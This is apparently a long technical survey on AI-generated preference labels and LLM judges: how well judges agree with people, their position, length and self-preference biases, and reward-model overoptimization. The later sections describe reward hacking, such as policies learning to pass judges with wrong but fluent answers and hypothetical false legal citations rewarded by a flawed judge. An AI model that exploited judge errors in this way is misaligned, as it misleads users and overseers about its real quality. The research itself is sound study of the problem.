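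On Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, the combined rules were right only 53% of the time. Adding the rules' labels to 2,895 human labels raised a reward model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 53.8 to 54.7. Adding them to 7,236 or more human labels brought no improvement. The researchers did not train a policy.

The rules did better at predicting labels derived from GPT-4's ratings, matching 64% of them in one dataset. The rule about numbers alone matched 72% when it applied. Labels of this kind can teach a reward model to rely on superficial features. For a question about when Nebraska joined the union, the rules ranked the reply "What year?" above one that gave the correct year, 1867.

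*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) replaced fixed rules with a discriminator, here a reward model that keeps learning. The policy writes two replies to a prompt, the discriminator labels the pair, and DPO updates the policy. At intervals, a trusted source labels a small batch of recent pairs, and these labels update both the discriminator and the policy. The batch can be chosen at random or from the pairs whose replies the discriminator scores most similarly, and the two methods usually performed about equally well.

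Fresh labels keep the discriminator accurate as the policy changes. A fixed reward model trained on 50,000 labels fell to roughly chance accuracy on some tasks, but the updated discriminator did not. In a task that rewarded the use of particular words, D2PO needed 100 trusted labels during training to reach a reward that took 300 without the discriminator. D2PO had no clear advantage in arithmetic.

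These results were for trained policies, but programs or other models, rather than people, provided the trusted labels. The chat results were mixed. With GPT-4 as the trusted source, D2PO scored 8.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.3% for the starting model. With a reward model called Eurus as the source, it scored 6.3%, compared with 10.4% for training with a fixed reward model.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses human labels to fit a probe, a small model that detects preference signals inside a judge without changing it. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the judge's own verdicts were close to random, and a policy trained on them with DPO scored 0.46, below chance. Training on the probe's labels instead raised the score to 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the correct labels. That test had 80 items, and on a less misleading benchmark the gain was only 0.016.

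### Sending likely mistakes to people

Routing gives people the comparisons that a filter would discard. In the example with 1,000 pairs, if people label all 250 discarded pairs correctly, the dataset has 915 correct labels, and close pairs still make up 30% of it. If people labelled 250 random pairs instead, the dataset would have about 858 correct labels. The advantage shrinks if people disagree about close pairs, as the psychiatrists did about replies to patients.

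Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences* (2025) is about learning which comparisons to send to people and which to a model. The policy then trains on both sets of labels together. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, find the model's likely mistakes as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The reward model scores both replies in each pair. A large lead for the chosen reply suggests that the label fits the general pattern. A negative lead means that the reward model disagrees with a label it trained on.
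3. The system flips the labels with the strongest disagreement, and people label the next most suspicious pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the labels with large leads. The process then repeats.

Human labels on 6% of Anthropic's dialogue data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The team then used the reward model to relabel the full dataset and trained policies with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their replies with the starting model's, giving these win rates:

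| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting human labels helped much more than adding the same number at random. Xu and colleagues think their policy beat the one trained only on human labels because their method removes noisy labels. But the lead is small, and people might have ranked the policies differently than Claude did.

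The method can miss mistakes that the reward model makes confidently. For example, a reward model that has learned GPT-4o's bias toward long lists scores them much higher than the alternatives, so those pairs are never sent to people. As a safeguard, people check a small sample of the apparently easy labels, less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with GPT-4o's labels, the developer revises the instructions given to GPT-4o.

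A pilot study sometimes shows that the model should not label the hard pairs at all. For *VA-Judger* (2026), a reward model for video with sound, researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, so annotators labelled all 9,146 hard pairs. Gemini then wrote reasoning for the reward model to learn from, and the researchers kept only reasoning that led to the human choice and matched the annotators' stated reasons. This left 4,436 examples, less than half of the hard pairs that people had labelled.

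The value of a human label also depends on how the annotator works. In one round of the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues found that filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 over the starting reward model. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and two replies added 0.4 points, while those who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2. These gains were measured in reward models, not in policies.

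### Whose preferences to collect

A routing system that only counts mistakes may serve some people badly, because a model can predict one group's preferences better than another's. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of human labels among people in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. A model first predicts from a profile which reply each person would choose. Each person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of those predictions. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to the reply that someone chooses, the squared error is 0.09, and a human label reduces it to zero.

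The true errors are unknown before anyone answers, so the method estimates them by comparing the model's predictions with those of three other models. It then repeatedly asks for the label with the highest value:

value ≈ estimated error × priority × (utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The priority lets a developer favour a chosen group, such as the intended users of a teaching assistant. The setting ρ controls how much extra weight goes to people whom the model predicts poorly. When ρ is 1, they get no extra weight. When ρ is −5, a question to someone with a utility of 0.75 counts about twice as much as an equally uncertain question to someone with a utility of 0.90.

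In the main experiments, the budget covered 20% of comparisons. On one collection of profiles from Africa, average utility rose from 82% to 90%, compared with 86% for random selection. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement expected from a full set of true labels. A competing method that also accounts for the variety of prompts achieved 50% to 59%. The absolute difference between the two was at most about half a percentage point of average utility.

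Choosing whom to favour affected the labels a lot but the policy only a little. Doubling a group's priority, with ρ at 1, raised the quality of its labels by 9 to 10 points. But across four combinations of settings, the trained policies' scores for people in the training data each varied by at most 0.13 points. In these experiments, finding the model's errors mattered much more than deciding whose errors to fix first.

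The profiles' preferences were synthetic, so no real person supplied the "human" labels. Ding and colleagues also asked 13 people to rank replies by how well they suited a profile. On average, the participants ranked the new method's policy about equal to one trained on all the true labels, and above policies that used random selection or the model's own uncertainty. The policy trained on all the true labels came first more often, in 38% of cases compared with 27% for the new method.

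## How closely judges agree with people, and where they err

Filtering and routing depend on how often a judge's labels match people's. Researchers test this by having people and a judge label the same replies or conversations, then comparing the labels. In results from 2026, agreement ranges from close to chance to nearly as high as agreement between people. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked, which items they chose and how they measured agreement.

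### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of it is luck, since two people who toss coins over pairs of replies will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. The chance level depends on how often each side gives each verdict. If a judge and a person each call 90% of replies safe, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. By a common convention, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement and one from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

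Plain kappa counts a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 the same as one between a 1 and a 5. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which tests how models word refusals, agreement was low on the two criteria with five-point scales, although the judge came within one point of the annotators' scores 70% to 90% of the time. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. In its quadratic form, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

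Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, measures how closely the judge's ordering of items matches people's. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. A judge that scores every conversation two points too high can still have a ρ of 1.

When annotators disagree, no judge can agree with all of them, but a judge that predicts the majority choice can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer Reply A. Two random annotators then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always chooses A agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time.

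### Judging whole conversations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested judges on CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who were told to talk for at least 25 minutes. The participants then answered survey questions, such as how much they had enjoyed the conversation. Their answers gave each of 1,636 conversations a success score from 0 to 1.

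The four judges were Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B worked only from transcripts, while the others worked from audio or a transcript. None is a frontier model, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest judges available in 2026.

Each judge scored conversations from 0 to 10. Phi-4, given the audio, had the highest correlation with the participants' success scores, at 0.32. Qwen3.5 reached 0.28. Both figures come from the best of several prompts, so a developer choosing a prompt in advance might get lower correlations.

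The researchers also checked how often a judge gave the higher score to the more successful of two conversations. One test paired the 91 most successful conversations with the 35 least successful. The other used 1,000 general pairs whose success scores differed by more than 0.1.

| Pairs | Best judge | Always choosing the longer transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least successful | 94.3% | 83.2% |
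| General pairs | 66.4% | 61.3% |

The judges could tell a very good conversation from a very bad one, but on general pairs the best judge was only 5 points better than a rule that ignores the content. Showing a judge both conversations at once did not clearly help. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, and Phi-4's accuracy fell to 50%.

Participants also knew things that a recording may not reveal, such as whether they were bored but polite. Züfle and colleagues did not ask outside listeners to rate the same conversations, so it is unclear how far above 0.32 such a listener would score.

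The second test does have a human ceiling. It uses 200 voice calls in which a person booked or rescheduled a flight with a human agent or one of four AI systems. Raters compared calls about the same task, choosing which agent had handled it better and which sounded more human.

| | Task success | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater against the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
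| Best judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Worst judge | 38.4% | 37.9% |

No judge beat the duration rule on task success, though Phi-4 beat it on humanness when given the audio. The worst judge, Qwen3-Omni with audio, did clearly worse than chance. Longer calls were usually worse here, although longer conversations were usually better in CANDOR. Always choosing the longer call would have scored 35%, so a preference for long conversations could explain much of Qwen3-Omni's result.

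### More favourable results

The best-known result on agreement between language-model judges and people comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 set of questions for chat assistants with human comparisons of the replies. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that GPT-4's judgements matched people's more than 80% of the time.

That figure has hardly risen since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that they agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same judges scored from 65% to 96%. The strongest judges are clearly better than the weakest, but the gap is small on MT-Bench, probably because people disagree about many of its pairs.

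Kappa on MT-Bench was only 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop from raw agreement, because 85% agreement with a chance level of 50% would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues excluded pairs that people called a tie from raw agreement, but they seem to have included them in kappa. A judge that seldom calls a tie gets most of those pairs wrong.

Several studies tested judges on conversations or on replies from chat assistants. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether a reply broke a particular rule about undesirable behaviour. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people rated 360 dialogues with coding agents on a three-point scale, and in *T1-Bench* (2026), people rated 60 conversations with AI agents from 1 to 5. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), nine models used software tools to help a simulated user who began with a vague request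 and then made two more. A judge decided whether each request had succeeded and scored the dialogue on five aspects of quality.

| What the judge assessed | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply breaks a rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | κ 0.71 | κ 0.76 |
| Whether a request succeeded (*ToolTurns*) | κ 0.68 | – |
| Five aspects of dialogue quality (*ToolTurns*) | weighted κ 0.53 | – |
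| Naturalness (*Dialogue SWE-Bench*) | weighted κ 0.70 | – |
| Coherence (*Dialogue SWE-Bench*) | weighted κ 0.51 | – |
| Helpfulness (*T1-Bench*) | ρ 0.53 | α 0.66 |
| Coherence (*T1-Bench*) | ρ 0.46 | α 0.69 |

The α in the last column is Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. It is not directly comparable with ρ.

Even if judges agreed well with people on dialogue quality, quality scores would not be a substitute for measuring task success. In *ToolTurns*, ranking the nine models by quality and by task success gave very different orders (ρ = 0.23). GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, 69.6%. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls, which helped its efficiency score whether or not users got what they asked for. On one problem, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality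 but failed all three requests.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports favourable results, but its five annotators could see the judge's scores on their screens while they rated 59 turns of dialogue. Weighted kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.71 for empathy, 0.53 for fit with the user's persona and 0.44 for human-like interaction, compared with 0.79, 0.67 and 0.67 between annotators. Both sets of figures may be too high, because seeing the judge's scores could pull annotators towards one another as well as towards the judge. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the risk and plan a larger study.

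*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on conversations without using human preferences as labels. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same source document and planted one flaw, such as a contradiction or a forgotten instruction, in one conversation of each pair. A judge had to choose the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

Of the 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and gpt-oss-20b last. According to the fitted ratings, on a pair where Gemini had an even chance of getting everything right, gpt-oss-20b would have about one chance in a thousand. In a random sample of 120 pairs, however, the researchers found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The ratings also may not predict agreement with people about tone, because finding a planted contradiction is different from recognising a tactful reply.

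### Why the figures differ

How closely judges agree with people depends partly on the task. They agree more on whether a request succeeded than on whether a dialogue was efficient or adaptable. Agreement can be close to zero when the quality being judged is vague. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 144 combinations of judge and settings for comparing replies to hateful messages. The highest kappa was 0.245 for coherence and 0.035 for suitability. These judges were mostly older open-weight models, such as Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

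A judge can do well on one test and poorly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Qwen3.5-27B's ratings correlated at 0.28 with participants' ratings in CANDOR, but at 0.85 with human ratings in *MultiTalk* (2026), where speech models took part in recorded meetings. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.90, also in *MultiTalk*.

The choice of items probably explains some of that gap. The 100 samples in *MultiTalk* came from five models, two of which could barely hold a conversation in Chinese. A judge can reach a high correlation on such a mix by separating failed replies from working ones. A well-trained policy produces few obvious failures, so the pairs it generates are more like CANDOR's general pairs than its extreme pairs.

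Some studies report how well a judge ranks whole systems, which is easier because errors on single conversations can average out. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the coherence judge's kappa was only 0.51, but the judge ordered 84.3% of pairs of systems the way people did. Agreement on system rankings is useful for choosing between finished models, but agreement on single items matters more for preference labels.

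### Noise and bias

Two judges with the same agreement rate can do very different damage to a reward model. Suppose people prefer Reply A with probability p, and a judge copies their choice but flips it at random at rate e. Reply A then wins with probability:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.7 and e is 0.2, Reply A wins 62% of the labels. The preference is weaker but still favours Reply A, as it will whenever e is below one half. A developer can make up for the noise by collecting more labels. It takes about 21 labels for a share of 70% to be two standard errors above an even split, and about 65 for a share of 62%.

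Suppose the shorter of two replies is better by 0.5 on the reward scale, so people choose it 62% of the time. A judge that adds a bonus of 0.8 for length puts the longer reply ahead by 0.3 and chooses it 57% of the time. Collecting more labels from this judge only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

A developer can tell noise from bias by repeating a comparison exactly and then repeating it with one irrelevant change. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of image editing, a Qwen3.5 judge reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when it saw the same comparison again and 60.9% when the two images were swapped. If each verdict flips at random with probability e, two runs disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which never exceeds 50%, so noise alone can't explain the 60.9%.

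Repeating the same prompt can make a biased judge look dependable. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts, with a reliability of at least 0.95, but were the two judges most affected by the order of the replies. The weaker judges in *RankJudge* also erred systematically, often labelling other kinds of flaw as evasion. The weakest overused that label by 41.6 percentage points.

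### Position

Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models generally did better, but price and release date do not reliably predict how well a model does.

Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. He gave them two identical replies and allowed ties, so a judge could avoid bias just by detecting that the replies were the same. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, where the texts differ but neither is much better, so tests with identical or very unequal replies can miss it.

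Position bias also varies with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. Long texts can be harder still. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one dataset.

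Judging each pair of responses in both orders and combining the results, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of a judge's consistent bias toward one position. If the judge doesn't otherwise favor either response, the combined result still won't show which is better.

### Length and formatting

Measurements of length bias are less consistent than those of position bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two replies' lengths and the verdict, at most 0.011 for any of the 21 judges. Soumik tested length directly with 50 pairs in which one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. He tested formatting with pairs that had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie.

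The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted reply minus the share in which it chose the other.

| Judge | Longer | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the two negative scores for length could be chance. The three positive ones are harder to attribute to chance, although the same three models showed almost no length bias in the other study. Both results can be right, because replies in ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length. A correlation across all those pairs can fail to show a preference for padding that appears when the content stays the same.

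Each of these judges chose a complete reply over the same reply cut off partway in at least 88% of pairs. They did not always choose the longer text.

Formatting had the largest effect on the judges in Soumik's tests, and human preferences don't explain it. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted reply 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

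AlpacaEval corrects for length after judging. As *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) explains, it fits a regression to the verdicts and removes the effect of length from the win rate. This brings its ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies. But it adjusts only a model's overall win rate, not the individual preference labels.

### Agreement with the user

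A judge may also favour replies that agree with the user. Suppose the tenant writes that landlords can never charge for floors, and one reply confirms this while the other corrects her. A developer can test the judge by reversing the opinion in her message, leaving both replies unchanged, and counting how often the verdict changes. Neither Soumik's four bias tests nor the bias audit by Norman and colleagues includes this check, so low bias scores in those studies do not rule out a preference for agreement.

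### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own replies or those of related models. Comparing a judge's average score for its own replies with its average for other models' replies is a poor test of this, because some models write better replies. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), this raw difference ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

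*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used a different control on medical questions, comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and the bias towards its whole model family was about as large. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding names offers little protection.

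In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, judges favoured models from their own family by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The judges decided many specific items rather than ranking whole answers, which might leave less room for favouritism. However, the medical study cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted under fully objective rubrics, so the bias has to be measured for each judge and task.

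A judge can also favour a model trained on its own replies or those of a related model, a bias called preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested this with pairs of student models, such as one trained on GPT-4o's replies and one on Gemini 1.5's, and used the teachers as judges. In an invented example, GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives it 45% on the same replies. Because the replies are the same, the 15-point gap must come from the judges. The paper suggests that a teacher with a distinctive style or format passes it on to the student, where the judge can reward it.

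Tang and colleagues also found that a judge could rank higher when it had written the test conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written and checked them. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed (ρ = 0.98).

The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the data. WildFeedback did not do this in its tests with GPT-4's replies.

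### How much corrections help

Soumik compared several corrections on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs. One was to judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts differed. Another was to ask for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A combined method used both, along with a rubric of five criteria.

| Correction | Judge | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 points |
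| Reasoning first | Claude Sonnet 4 | +7.3 points |
| Combined | Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.5 points |
| Combined | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +7.5 points |
| Combined | Llama 3.3 70B | +4.5 points |

The second, third and fourth gains remain significant after a correction for testing 20 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed smaller gains that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method had the best result in the study, with 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

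Some of the improvement in agreement may come from judges calling more ties, since MT-Bench's human labels include them. Basic DPO cannot use ties, so the training labels may improve less than the agreement rate does.

Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, a majority vote of eight judges matched people's choice of A, B or a tie only about half the time. A single small judge, Qwen3-8B, did better after training on human preferences. Agreement among judges is also no substitute for human labels. The three judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.84, but that figure does not include any human verdicts.

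Better prompts may not make up for a weak judge. Tang and colleagues wrote four new prompts to address Claude Opus 4.7's mistakes, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. None raised its accuracy to that of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, so the researchers recommend changing the judge instead.

Calibration solves the narrower problem of judges using the same scale differently. Züfle and colleagues selected 32 CANDOR conversations with known human scores. A developer runs a new judge on these and rescales its scores to match the human mean (0.785) and standard deviation (0.094). If the judge's scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, an 8 is one standard deviation above the mean and becomes 0.785 + 0.094 = 0.879. On the flight calls, which were not used for calibration, this cut the average distance between the judges' score distributions from 1.44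 to 0.29.

Rescaling makes scores from different judges easier to compare, but it doesn't change how each judge ranks conversations, so preference labels made by comparing two scores from the same judge would stay the same.

It also assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every model and at every point in a conversation. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, the judge overrated empathy by 0.18 points early in a conversation and by 0.50 points later. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge lowered empathy scores by an average of 11 points out of 100. Gong and colleagues describe this as a uniform shift, but in their small sample the change ranged from −61 for one model to +31 for another, so no single rescaling could correct both.

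## What happens when a model is trained to please the judge

Agreement tests such as MT-Bench use replies that existed before anyone trained a policy against the judge. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. A judging error that is rare in the test can therefore become common when the judge scores the trained policy's replies.

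Suppose a judge ranks replies to the tenant perfectly, except that it gives its top score to any reply that confidently cites a nonexistent law. The starting policy writes such a reply once in 1,000 attempts, so a test on 200 replies would probably miss the problem. Best-of-N selection shows the tenant a false citation 0.1% of the time when N is 1, 10% when N is 100 and 63% when N is 1,000.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Suppose all the other replies get the same reward and the false reply gets 1 more. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective then keeps the false reply's share below 1% when β is 0.5 but raises it to 96% when β is 0.1.

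### Why high scores become less reliable

Even before training, an overall agreement figure can overstate how well a judge picks the best of several replies. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared these with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the replies were good or all were poor. Picking the best of four replies by GPT-5's scores gave 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick.

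GRPO and DPO learn from differences between replies to the same conversation, so the lower correlation matters more for training, although Landesberg tested only selecting replies, not training. Part of the weakness came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two similar replies the same score 67% of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 achieved 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two replies directly, up from 21%.

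Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. In the simplest case, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyse in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the score is the true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution and are measured from their averages, then:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

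If the noise in the judge's scores has the same variance as the replies' true quality, a reply that scores 3 points above the mean is expected to be only 1.5 points better than the mean. Higher-scoring replies are still better on average, so this kind of noise cannot explain why a policy gets worse as its scores rise.

Quality declines only if the reward model's errors grow as the replies become more unusual. Among ordinary replies to the tenant, longer ones may be better because they include practical advice, so a reward model can learn to favour length. This rule works until the policy starts writing 2,000 words about floor scratches, because the reward model's training data contained no replies like that. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI's policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

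### The curves from 2022

Measuring the decline with people would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the large model. Its score first rose and then fell, along these curves:

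- best-of-n selection: quality = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and quality is the gain over the starting model. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.

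For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the first curve gives:

| Replies to choose from (n) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Choosing from 60,000 replies is hardly better than choosing from 4, although the proxy's score is much higher. The coefficients are invented, but the team fitted a formula of this shape to data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

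The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more slowly than the curve for best-of-n selection and peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection did for a similar gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Proxies were more robust when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the quality available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

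The stand-in for people was itself a reward model, built like the proxies, so the curves don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. A judge that mislabels pairs creates this kind of gap, and a rising score from the large model would not reveal it.

### What later work changed

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but policies trained with it can decline in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. GPT-4 was the judge. Correcting for length during training changed the win rates but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

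The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how many comparisons a developer needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best attainable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

When K is less than log M, the policy has not yet learned all it can from the labels. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the proxy. Extra labels help slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

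To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and trained small proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its labels. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained almost as much, and a linear fit in M explained 57%. The team tested selecting and reweighting stored replies, but didn't train a policy. The theory also assumes that labels are wrong only at random, so it doesn't cover a judge that consistently prefers long lists.

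Quality can fall without rising first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from a judge that saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it.

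In the worst result, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100% while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the same policy's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% and its accuracy stayed at 33%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the judge was the cause of that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers.

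Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluently written. One gave the number of pictures three people had drawn as 5, 8 and 28, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judges were already accepting wrong answers before training began, and training made such answers more common. An answer key exposed the problem here, but there is none for advice to the tenant, so the same rise in acceptance could look like progress.

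### A judge of everyday conversation

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found an even larger gap between a judge's scores and people's choices. They trained a model on DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote about everyday subjects. They cut the training conversations at every turn to make 76,052 examples. In each one, the model read the conversation so far and predicted what the next person would say.

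The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, and the same model served as the judge. For each conversation the policy wrote 16 candidate lines. The judge compared each candidate with the line that the person had really written and scored two criteria from 0 to 1:

- **Semantic similarity:** the candidate has the same meaning and intent as the real line.
- **Information completeness:** it includes all the relevant information from the real line.

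The reward was the sum of the two scores, and GRPO trained the policy with a weak KL penalty. One version wrote out its reasoning before the line, and another did not.

The judge had passed a reasonable check. On 50 lines annotated by people, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with the annotators' scores at more than 0.5 on the two criteria the team kept. The team dropped intention and style because the correlations there were only about 0.35. Claude cost too much to run in training, so the team used the small judge, whose scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5.

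For comparison, Gandhi and colleagues trained two models without a judge. They trained the first with ordinary fine-tuning on the human lines. The second wrote a thought first, and its reward was the log-probability it then gave the real human line, so a thought earned reward only by making that line easier to predict.

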